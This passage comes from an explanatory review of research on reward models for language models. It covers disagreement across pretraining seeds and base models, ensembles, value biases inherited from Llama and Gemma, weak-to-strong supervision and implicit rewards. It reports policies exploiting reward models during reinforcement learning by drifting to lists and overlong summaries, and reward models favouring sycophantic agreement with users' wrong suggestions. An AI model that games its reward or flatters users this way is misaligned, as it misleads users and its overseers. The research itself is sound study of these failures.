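| Helpful replies, 770 million | 68.5 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
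| Helpful replies, 3 billion | 69.2 | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Changing only the fine-tuning seed also caused substantial disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also reports disagreement among ten reward models that shared a Gemma base model, a preference dataset and part of their fine-tuning. Their scores for the same responses differed by more than a constant offset.

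The reward models in the table disagree partly because the test is hard. With only two responses to choose from, reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and each further response adds another chance to differ. Different choices can also be harmless if the two best responses are about equally good. Measuring how highly other reward models score one model's chosen response is therefore more informative.

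For summaries and the 3-billion-parameter models, choosing the best of 16 raised the average reward by 1.78 when measured with the reward model used to choose. The gain was 1.58 when measured with reward models that had the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds, and 1.35, about three quarters of the original figure, with reward models that had different pretraining seeds. Noise leads any imperfect reward model to overestimate the outputs it selects, but that also applies when only the fine-tuning seed differs, so the further drop from 1.58 to 1.35 is due to pretraining.

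Reward models built on larger base models did not clearly agree more, although their held-out accuracy rose with each increase in size. As the base models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, agreement across pretraining seeds fell from 45 to 40 per cent for summaries and rose from 41 to 44 per cent for helpful replies. The gap between agreement within and across pretraining seeds narrowed, mainly because reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed less. If pretraining led reward models to the true reward, and did so more reliably at larger sizes, agreement across pretraining seeds should have risen steadily.

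This result supports the sceptics' claim that a different base model can lead to a different reward that fits the comparisons about as well. The base models here were as similar as separate pretraining runs can be, so pretraining on different text might cause more disagreement. But the models are small and old. The experiment also used a fixed set of comparisons for each task, only about 22,000 for helpful replies, so it can't show how much of the disagreement would remain with more comparisons.

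Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to write summaries with reinforcement learning, sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps, and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The correlation between their rankings fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was much lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds. Training a policy on one reward model's scores therefore tends to move it towards outputs that the others would rank differently.

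### What averaging reward models can fix

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores in an ensemble should cancel some of those mistakes. Gleave and Irving had reported disappointing results with such ensembles and suspected that the members were too alike because they shared a base model. Eisenstein and colleagues could test this by comparing five reward models that shared a pretraining seed with five that had different pretraining seeds.

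Preference comparisons don't determine a reward model's scores completely, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. This is harmless for a single reward model, but five reward models may score the same response from five different baselines, which makes the lowest or median score meaningless. To address this, the team first added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which centres each pair's rewards near zero.

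The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which the summary an ensemble picked as the best of 64 beat one from the starting policy. A larger T5 reward model judged each pair.

| Reward used to choose | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Average of five, same pretraining seed | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Average of five, different pretraining seeds | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

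Using different pretraining seeds more than doubled the benefit of averaging at the two larger sizes. Five models of 770 million parameters each did about as well as one model of 3 billion, though the five had slightly more parameters in total. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could make the same mistakes. However, ensembles also had higher win rates than single reward models under a second judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2 that was not trained on those comparisons.

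Averaging also reduced the loss of quality when reinforcement learning used a weaker KL penalty, but did not always prevent it. With one 220-million-parameter reward model, the judge's average score for the policy's summaries dropped from −0.40 to −1.78 when the weight on the KL penalty fell from 0.1 to 0.01. With five of that size from different pretraining seeds, it dropped from −0.37 to −0.82. The T5 judge's scores showed no such drop for ensembles of larger reward models with different pretraining seeds. But when PaLM 2 was the judge, win rates fell as policies moved further from their starting point, even with the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

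Simple statistics explain the limit of averaging. Suppose each reward model's error on some response has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. For an average of m models,

variance of the average's error = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

If each model's error has variance σ², averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.2σ². If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². The expected variance among the members' scores is σ²(1 − ρ), so the members disagree less as their errors become more correlated. If they all make the same error, they agree perfectly and the average is as wrong as any of them. Some ensemble methods lower a response's reward when the members disagree about it, but this does not correct an error that they share.

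Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors in reinforcement learning with the 770-million-parameter reward models:

- Replies meant to be helpful increasingly took the form of lists. About 8 per cent of the replies in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected replies alike. After training, the share was about 50 per cent for three of the five reward models and for their average.
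- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the trained policy's summaries were far longer than any length the annotators typically chose.
- Summaries rewarded for factual consistency became shorter and lost their numbers.

The lists are the clearest case of underspecification. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the comparisons gave little direct reason to reward them, yet most of the reward models did. The five versions of T5 shared a design and a source of text, so pretraining may have biased most of them towards lists, like the shared bias towards length in the two-feature example. Lists may also correlate with some other quality that annotators liked.

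The loss of numbers, by contrast, comes from the researchers' choice to reward only factual consistency. A short, vague summary contains little that could contradict its source, so it correctly scores highly on that measure. No ensemble could correct this choice of reward, and averaging brought little benefit on that task.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the shared errors. Ensembles usually estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, where small differences between members change the classification. They tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data because the members extrapolate in the same way, and reinforcement learning pushes policies into those regions.

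### Disagreement between larger language models

T5 with 3 billion parameters is a small model by current standards. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how disagreement changes with size across several families of newer models. They studied next-word prediction, not rewards, which makes it possible to separate the errors that models share from those they don't. The average error of the members splits exactly into two parts:

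average member's loss − lowest possible loss = (average member's loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − lowest possible loss).

The pooled loss is the loss of the members' combined predictions. The first part on the right is the improvement from pooling, which comes entirely from disagreement. The second part is the error that remains after pooling, including any mistakes all the members share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the two parts visible and invisible, because measuring how much the models disagree reveals only the first.

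Disagreement shrank slowly as models grew. In the public model families, it was proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.12 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by only 24 to 37 per cent, and halving it would take a model between 32 and about 320 times as large. In the small character-level models where the team could test the effect of more training data, it barely reduced disagreement after an early phase. On specialised material such as chess games and mathematical proofs, disagreement could be several times higher.

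The shared error fell faster, by an estimated 42 to 53 per cent for each tenfold increase in size. This is encouraging for optimists, because an ensemble can't detect shared error. But the estimate depends on the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows exactly. It also comes from next-word prediction, where every prediction can be checked directly against the training text. A reward model has no similar check where nobody has compared the relevant outputs, and there is no reason to expect the shared error to fall at the same rate there.

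The paper also explains why reward models built on one public base model may understate the uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained models together for part of the way and then let them continue separately. The share of the disagreement lost, compared with fully separate runs, was about

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

Sharing the first half of training removed about 63 per cent of the disagreement, and by extrapolation sharing the first nine tenths would remove about 82 per cent. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the remaining disagreement by a factor of two to four. Reward models fine-tuned from one copy of Llama share all of their pretraining. If the same pattern holds for rewards, close agreement between them is weak evidence of how much reward models with different pretraining would disagree.

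Adding a training term that rewarded disagreement made the models disagree more, but it also made each one less accurate and removed most of the extra benefit from pooling them.

### Base models from different developers

Random seeds produce accidental differences between reward models, but base models from different companies may also differ systematically. If they do, a developer who picks a base model also picks some of its values. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in ten highly ranked public reward models, six built on versions of Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2.

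The team asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which covers all possible one-token answers without sampling. A token is a word or part of a word, and Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 of them and Gemma's about 256,000. One developer had built reward models on both Llama and Gemma with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in how differently pairs of models ranked the tokens.

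Christian and colleagues also had the reward models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. On average, two reward models ordered about 78 per cent of pairs the same way (a Kendall correlation of 0.55). A reward model and the human ranking agreed on only about 65 per cent of pairs. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

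The reward models agreed with each other more than with the website's visitors, as one would expect if they shared some errors. For example, the visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320. But the visitors saw pictures, answered a slightly different question and weren't a representative sample, so some of the difference may not be error. The ten reward models also came from different developers, who used different data and training methods.

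*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 follow-up by much of the same team, examined the contrast between love and freedom more closely. It used psychologists' dictionaries of agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. Ten leading reward models, again based on Llama and Gemma, scored the dictionary words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts reworded the question about the greatest thing ever, and half asked about the worst.

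In rankings of the greatest thing, reward models based on Llama placed agency words higher and communion words lower than those based on Gemma did. In rankings of the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a bias toward certain words. The effect size d was between 0.40 and 0.43, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. For two normal distributions that far apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds one from the lower about 61 per cent of the time.

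On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, against 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama. Both groups therefore favored communion words over agency words, though Gemma's preference was stronger. Results for a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the two families went in the same direction whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. This looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a difference in values.

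The base models' word probabilities showed the same contrast before any reward training. For each answer, the team measured how much more probable one model made it than another model did. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, this measure favored Llama more for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap always grew with the size of the Gemma model, and it grew with the size of the Llama model with one exception.

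That is only indirect evidence against the optimists' prediction that better base models lead to more agreement, because the measurement used the probabilities of language models, not the scores of trained reward models. The measure also gives more weight to probable words, so it can rise simply because a larger model is more confident in the answer it already favoured. The team's reward models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether the difference between trained reward models grows with size.

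### How the difference changes during training

To isolate the effect of the base model, the follow-up study trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons and settings. It saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and scored the full vocabulary with each copy. On a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. Training on the comparisons raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families".

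The gap then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The models hadn't yet trained on all the comparisons once, but new comparisons no longer brought the two closer. This doesn't look like training steadily reducing the prior's influence, although settings such as the learning rate may have contributed to the plateau. Training also used LoRA, which limits how far a network can move from its base model.

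The team next varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000, using a second dataset. The final gap generally shrank as comparisons were added, and about 100,000 or more seemed necessary to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. That figure applies to two small models and one pair of values.

Two further results limit this finding. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B, from a third model family, favoured communion words even more than the one based on Gemma. It still differed from the other two after 106,000 comparisons, and the gap may even have widened during training on the first dataset. Two published reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developer used a regulariser, an extra training term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this probably preserved some of the base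 model's values too. The follow-up calls for more targeted experiments before attributing the difference to either the base model or the regulariser.

The follow-up cites a 2026 study by Murthy and colleagues, who traced how language models trade off competing values during preference training. They also found that differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed but did not disappear.

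*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) partly replicates this result with other behaviours. Three of its five reward models came from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but had different base models. The table compares these three with a fourth that another developer, the Allen Institute for AI, built on Llama. The first column of results is the correlation between how much confidence a reward model prefers in an answer and whether the reward model gets the question right. The second is how often it favours a user's wrong suggestion on questions it can otherwise answer.

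| Base model | Training pipeline | Correlation of confidence with correctness | Agreement with wrong suggestions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Skywork | 0.35 | 31 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | Skywork | 0.18 | 24 |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | Skywork | 0.07 | 43 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Allen Institute | 0.27 | 58 |

Of the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, which were trained with the same pipeline, the Llama-based one was better calibrated and the Qwen-based one agreed less often with mistaken users, so a developer would have no general reason to trust one base model over the other. The two Llama-based models agreed with mistakes at rates of 31 and 58 per cent, a wider gap than between the two Skywork models, so the comparisons and the training method mattered more for this behaviour than the base model did.

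### Which differences more comparisons can remove

Optimists can reply that these disagreements result from too little data. If the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly closes at 100,000 comparisons, a developer with millions of comparisons need not worry about which base model to use.

The reply is right for some features of a response and wrong for others, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose two base models lead to different initial weights on one feature, and that training treats each initial weight as a prior belief of strength k. Let v measure how much the compared responses differ in that feature, independently of everything else. In a linear model, after n comparisons,

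remaining gap = initial gap / (1 + nv/k).

Suppose 100,000 comparisons shrink the gap for one feature to a tenth of its initial size. For a second feature with the same k but a hundredth of the variation, the same comparisons would leave 92 per cent of the gap, and shrinking it to a tenth would take 10 million. If a feature never varies independently, v is zero and no number of comparisons shrinks the gap. A larger k has the same effect as a smaller v, so the persistent gap for Qwen could mean either that its initial preference was stronger or that the comparisons provided too little information about it.

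Comparisons can therefore remove a base model's influence on qualities that vary freely in ordinary responses, such as tone, length or directness. Agency and communion seem to be an intermediate case. Few annotators compare "Love" with "Freedom" as one-word answers, but they do compare advice about careers, families and friendships. The reward models evidently generalised from comparisons like these.

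For other features, ordinary preference data contains few relevant comparisons. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested leading public reward models on pairs that contrasted stereotyped statements with alternatives. The models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones, and a higher rank on a general benchmark didn't predict less gender or occupational bias. This may be because few comparisons involve these stereotypes, or because the annotators held them too, in which case more of their comparisons would make the bias worse.

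Some outputs also have no comparisons at all. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies produced list-filled replies only after optimisation, so nobody had compared those replies with ordinary ones. Developers can collect new comparisons of the trained policy's outputs and repeat the process, but v stays close to zero for any quality that annotators can't detect.

Agreement after a lot of data also shows only that the comparisons now dominate the prior, and the reward models may still have converged on something other than what people want. All five of Fein and colleagues' reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. Adding an expression of doubt to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. Annotators often reward confidence, so this fault could come from the comparisons, in which case changing the base model wouldn't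 remove it.

Curating training data to remove a bias can also introduce the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred a correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer was padded to more than twice its length. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had become biased against length and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

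A small amount of data can be enough to correct a reward model when the developer knows which feature is at fault. Fein and colleagues took pairs of responses that differed in one respect, such as stated confidence, and averaged the differences between the paired hidden states. They removed the resulting direction from the hidden states before the reward head computed its score. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39, which was higher than for the Llama-based model. The method failed for agreement with users because removing the tendency to accept wrong suggestions also weakened the tendency to accept right ones.

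Disagreement between reward models can help find such features. Where models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen rank the same responses differently, a few hundred human judgements would show which rankings are right, and could then be added to the training data. Comparing models can't reveal mistakes that all the base models share.

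## Whether language reward models extrapolate to what people meant

To find out whether pretraining favours the reward people intended rather than a mistake all the base models share, researchers need questions with a known right answer. These must also be questions on which a reward model that learned the intended rule would choose differently from one that learned something correlated with it. Some researchers train reward models on ordinary comparisons and test them on unusual ones. Others train them on labels that contain mistakes and check whether the models repeat them.

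### Following the instruction or sounding right

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran a broad early test of this kind in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with a source dataset and a target dataset. For each shift, they trained a reward model on about 650 source examples and tested it on unseen target examples. Most examples paired a response that plainly followed an instruction with one that plainly didn't. The main reward models were copies of LLaMA-30B, a base model from Meta, with a new linear head and LoRA fine-tuning.

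Many of the shifts were large, and the reward models generalized well across most of them. One trained only on Python programming questions reached 84 per cent accuracy on questions about US history. Another, trained on easy pattern puzzles, reached 75 per cent on much harder ones. A reward model trained on ordinary Python was tested on an altered version of the language and reached 96 per cent of the accuracy that LLaMA-30B reached after training on the altered version.

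Clymer and colleagues also built distribution shifts to probe for particular mistakes. In one simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks but not to answer in capitals, even though doing so would earn $100. On questions like this, a reward model trained on a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions was right only about half the time. Without these tests, the earlier results would have been good evidence that fine-tuning picks out a general concept of following instructions.

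The table shows some results for reward models trained on narrower subjects. The third column gives the accuracy of a simple baseline that picks the response to which LLaMA-30B assigns a higher probability. The last column gives the accuracy after training on examples of the target kind, as an estimate of what the base model can do.

| Trained on | Tested on | More probable response, % | Reward model, % | Trained on the target kind, % |
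|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 13.8 | 12.4 | 100.0 |
| Programming | Requests for a wrong answer | 18.4 | 42.4 | 95.2 |
| Programming | Common misconceptions | 40.7 | 58.8 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 48.3 | 45.6 | 91.9 |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 36.8 | 13.2 | 100.0 |
| Pattern puzzles | Sycophancy towards a user | 51.6 | 94.4 | 96.8 |

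When the instruction asked for an unhelpful answer, the reward model trained on history chose the helpful one 88 per cent of the time, so it could evidently tell the two apart. But in the history questions, the response that followed the instruction was also the accurate one. The labels therefore fitted a reward for accuracy as well as a reward for following instructions, and training produced the wrong one. This is the two-feature problem again, with real language in place of accuracy and length.

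The success in the last row is odd because the reward model trained on everyday instructions and exam questions scored only about 42 per cent on the same test of sycophancy, although its training data look far more relevant than pattern puzzles do. Averaged over all the probing shifts, reward models beat guessing by about one percentage point, compared with about 30 points on the merely large shifts. They were nearly always right on some probing shifts and nearly always wrong on others, so they weren't guessing.

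### Why probable text scores well

The reward models tended to fail where the simple baseline failed, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies across the 69 shifts. The reward models agreed with the baseline on 70 per cent of the target examples but were right on only 66 per cent. They were therefore slightly better at predicting which response the base model assigned a higher probability than at predicting which response followed the instruction.

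This is surprising because nothing in a reward model's design makes it prefer probable text. The head starts from random weights, and swapping the labels "better" and "worse" would reverse every score. One explanation Clymer and colleagues considered is that the base model might be more capable on the examples where both did well. But training on examples of the target kind brought accuracy close to 100 per cent on most datasets, including those on which the reward models failed.

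A second possibility is that the reward models learned to use probability as a shortcut. An answer can be wrong in more ways than it can be right, so bad responses tend to be harder to predict. In the training data for the large shifts, the better response was also the more probable one 78 per cent of the time. If reward models had learned this shortcut from the comparisons, those whose training data supported it best should have relied on it most, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). When the team trained on data in which the better response was usually the less probable one, the correlation with the baseline disappeared, but it didn't turn negative, as it should have if the models had learned the shortcut.

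Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning more readily uses features that are common in pretraining text, such as helpfulness or agreeableness, and that these features also make a response probable. They call their evidence for this weak. If they are right, pretraining acts much like the larger feature scale in the two-feature example, where the larger feature got most of the weight.

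This bias usually helps. Most replies that people write to a history question, for example, are attempts to answer it, so a preference for that sort of text gives good rewards on most subjects. The preference fails when someone asks for something that people rarely write, such as a deliberately wrong answer.

As the reward models grew from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, their accuracy rose on the large shifts but, on average, not on the probing ones. Their mistakes also overlapped more with the baseline's. If better base models steadily steered training towards the intended reward, one would expect the opposite. However, the models cover only a tenfold range of sizes and are far weaker than current ones. A newer base model, trained on many examples of assistants following unusual instructions, might assign high probability to different responses and make fewer of these particular mistakes.

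### Labels from a weaker model

Clymer and colleagues' labels were mostly correct but left questions open. Burns and colleagues, whose work appeared in the same year, studied labels that were wrong. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on the result. The small model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

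PGR = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher is 60 per cent accurate, the strong student 65 per cent and the ceiling 80 per cent, the PGR is 25 per cent. A student that only matches its teacher's accuracy has a PGR of zero.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence implies another, the largest students often had a PGR above 50 per cent. In reward modelling on the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the PGR was usually about 10 per cent and almost never exceeded 20, even when the student was only slightly stronger than its teacher. Results on the language tasks are therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will avoid reproducing its annotators' mistakes.

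Two methods that helped on other tasks did not solve this. The first adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. It raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the widest gap between teacher and student. The second trains a chain of models, each slightly stronger than the one that labelled its data. It helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modelling, where no method the team tried came close to recovering the full gap.

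The most useful method for reward modelling used no preference labels. Before training the strong model on the weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the prompts and responses in the comparison data, including the responses that people had ranked worst. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. They then stopped training when accuracy on the correct labels was highest, which is possible only when those labels are available. With both changes, the PGR reached 30 to 40 per cent.

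The gain from predicting text fits the elicitation hypothesis fairly well. The extra training didn't show the model which response people preferred, so it presumably made features relevant to the judgement easier to elicit with the labels. But some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the text may have contained information about what a good response looks like.

The experiment's results may be better than human supervision would produce, for two reasons. First, students had some trouble copying their teachers' mistakes, and larger students copied them less. A model pretrained on human writing may copy human mistakes much more easily than those of a small network. Second, the students' pretraining text contained many examples of people doing the tasks well, which is the performance the labels were meant to elicit. Neither advantage is guaranteed when the outputs are beyond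 what people can do or judge.

### Gains that stay within one dataset

Burns and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons from the same source as the training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the student's advantage over its teacher extends to other preference data. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small teacher on the labels of half of one dataset, then trained an 8-billion-parameter student on the teacher's labels for the other half. Both models then judged comparisons from all three datasets on the same theme.

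The table shows the percentage accuracy of reward models trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of graded human preferences. The models were tested on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs and on pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The anchored student is explained below.

| Reward model | Llama, HelpSteer3 | Llama, Anthropic | Qwen, HelpSteer3 | Qwen, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher, HelpSteer3's labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 75.7 | 59.4 |
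| 8 billion, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 59.4 |
| 8 billion, teacher's labels, anchored | 77.6 | 61.2 | 76.1 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion, HelpSteer3's labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 79.2 | 58.4 |
| 8 billion, the test dataset's own labels | 79.3 | 72.6 | 79.2 | 71.3 |

The ordinary Llama student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but was close to chance on Anthropic's comparisons. In the bottom two rows, 8-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer3's own labels still fell 12 or 13 points short of those trained on Anthropic's labels. The Qwen model even did slightly worse than the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, despite being several times larger and having equally good labels.

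Le and colleagues measured how much accuracy students lost to the teacher's mistakes and how much to the change of dataset, across all 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and unfamiliar test dataset. On average, students trained on the teacher's weak labels were 6.37 points less accurate than models trained directly on the test dataset's labels. Students trained on the training dataset's own labels still fell 5.22 points short, so the change of dataset accounted for most of the gap and the teacher's mistakes for only 1.15 points.

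They suspect that fine-tuning pulls the network's features towards the quirks of one dataset. To counter this, they added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = preference loss + λ · (average squared distance between the student's hidden states and the base model's),

where the distance covers only the tokens of the responses and λ is a small weight. This is the anchored student in the table. For Llama, anchoring raised accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent, as high as with HelpSteer3's own labels. Across all the combinations, it cut the part of the gap due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23.

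The team also froze each Llama student, trained a linear classifier on its hidden states with HelpSteer3's labels, and tested the classifier on Anthropic's comparisons. Its accuracy was 55.1 per cent with the ordinary student's features and 60.0 per cent with the anchored student's. Ordinary training had therefore made useful information harder to read from the features, which is some evidence that the base model's features are worth preserving. But a penalty a hundred times stronger lowered accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons to 58.2 per cent, so keeping the features as close as possible to the original wasn't best. Anchoring also made the Qwen student worse on those comparisons at every strength and layer the team tried.

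Le and colleagues' datasets differ in many ways at once, so the 5.22 points can't be read as the share of preferences that pretraining failed to fill in, and the paper doesn't claim that. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data, and GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, the third helpfulness dataset. Where two groups of annotators want different things, a reward model can be right about one group and lose points on the other, and no pretraining prior could satisfy both. Clymer and colleagues' probing questions are a cleaner test of whether reward models extrapolate to what people meant, because it is clear what it means to avoid answering in capitals.

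### What a proof of elicitation assumes

The theorem by Awano and Suzuki, also from May 2026, gives conditions under which weak labels elicit what a strong model has learned. It assumes that pretraining has already found the right subspace and that the strong model's neurons are sorted into groups by task before training on the weak labels starts.

The teacher's direction must also be close to the true one. In a subspace of s dimensions, the mismatch between them can be at most about 1/√s. With s = 100, and ignoring constants, the cosine of the angle between the two directions must be at least 0.9. The teacher's error limits how good the student's guarantee can get. When Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its teacher, they mean that it learns the task while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the teacher never had. The theorem doesn't explain how a student could correct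 a teacher that consistently scores length instead of quality.

Awano and Suzuki prove that ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, with examples spread over the whole space, can pull the features for related tasks towards the new task. In a simulation with two related tasks, the neurons for the second task became closely aligned with the first (0.8, where 1 would be perfect) before the network had finished learning it. With a weak teacher and examples drawn from the right subspace, those neurons did not shift.

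This result differs from that of Le and colleagues, whose weak labels did harm the features, but the training also differed. In the theory, the teacher labels the strong model's own responses, while Le and colleagues' students learned from a fixed dataset, as in the theory's ordinary fine-tuning. The theory may also explain the result on predicting text, since extra training on the prompts and responses would concentrate the strong model's own outputs in the relevant subspace, where it learns most from the labels.

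The proof covers only the directions of the features, not the weights that combine them into a reward. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting those weights to the teacher's scores in the standard way would push the weights on every other task towards zero, because the teacher's scores contain no information about those tasks. The network would still represent the other things people care about, but its reward would not depend on them.

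### Two rewards from the same base model

To compare implicit rewards with the usual linear head, Razin and colleagues trained pairs of reward models from the same base model, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. One of each pair had a linear head on the hidden features h. The other was implicit and took its reward from the probabilities of the response's tokens:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

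where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before training.

The difference shows up in what a single training step does to a response outside the training data. Suppose the hidden features stay fixed and the step uses a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻. With a linear head, the reward of another response y′ to a prompt x′ changes in proportion to

h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)).

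The change in the reward for y′ depends only on the hidden features. If the network represents meaning well and y′ means much the same as the chosen response, the reward for y′ goes up even if the two share no words.

With the implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the tokens match. The probabilities of all next tokens add up to one, so making "Yes" more likely at the start of a reply lowers the probability of alternatives such as "Certainly". Training on one reply can therefore lower the reward of the other, even though the hidden features before the first word are the same for both. For one-word responses and fixed features, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model never exceeds 50 per cent accuracy on words missing from its training data, however long it trains. A linear head can rank those words correctly if the features separate them in the right way.

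They then trained both kinds of reward model to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree, using four replies of each type. Both kinds ranked these replies perfectly, even for new statements. When the team reworded the replies, the linear heads remained perfect, but the implicit reward models ranked nearly all the paraphrases backwards, with an accuracy of only 2 per cent.

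The next table gives average accuracy in per cent for six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either general chat or mathematics.

| Training data | Test | Linear head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
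| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The clearest comparison is on mathematics, where the two kinds of reward model were equally accurate on held-out problems, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer either. But on problems from another benchmark, one was almost perfect and the other was close to chance. The results for chat are less clear because the implicit reward models had already done worse on held-out pairs.

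Implicit reward models sometimes do better than those with a linear head. After training on chat, they were ten points more accurate on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. They did rule out one popular explanation for the weaknesses of implicit rewards, that such a model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. In a test on graphs, implicit reward models learned to be 99.3 per cent accurate at recognising routes that visit every point once and return to the start, but couldn't produce a single correct route.

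When the comparisons fit several rewards, the architecture helps determine which one training produces. Two developers could use the same base model and comparisons but different architectures, and get rewards that score a paraphrase differently. Unlike the pretraining prior, the architecture is easy to change and test. Testing with paraphrases requires few new human labels, because a reworded answer should usually keep its rank.

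### How much of the elicitation hypothesis survives

The elicitation hypothesis combines a claim about what the base model represents with a claim about what preference labels select. The first claim has held up fairly well. For example, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model on a weak model's labels, then trained a linear classifier with correct labels on the fine-tuned model's hidden features. The classifier averaged 78 per cent accuracy, up from 72 per cent with the original features, and clearly beat the fine-tuned model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the hidden features, but the model's own answers still didn't fully reflect it.

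High accuracy after training on examples of the target kind, as in Clymer and colleagues' table, is weaker evidence for the claim, because a few hundred examples can teach a network something new. After such training, LLaMA-7B reached 99 per cent accuracy on logic puzzles about ranking materials by density, and Clymer and colleagues suspect that the training created a circuit for these puzzles.

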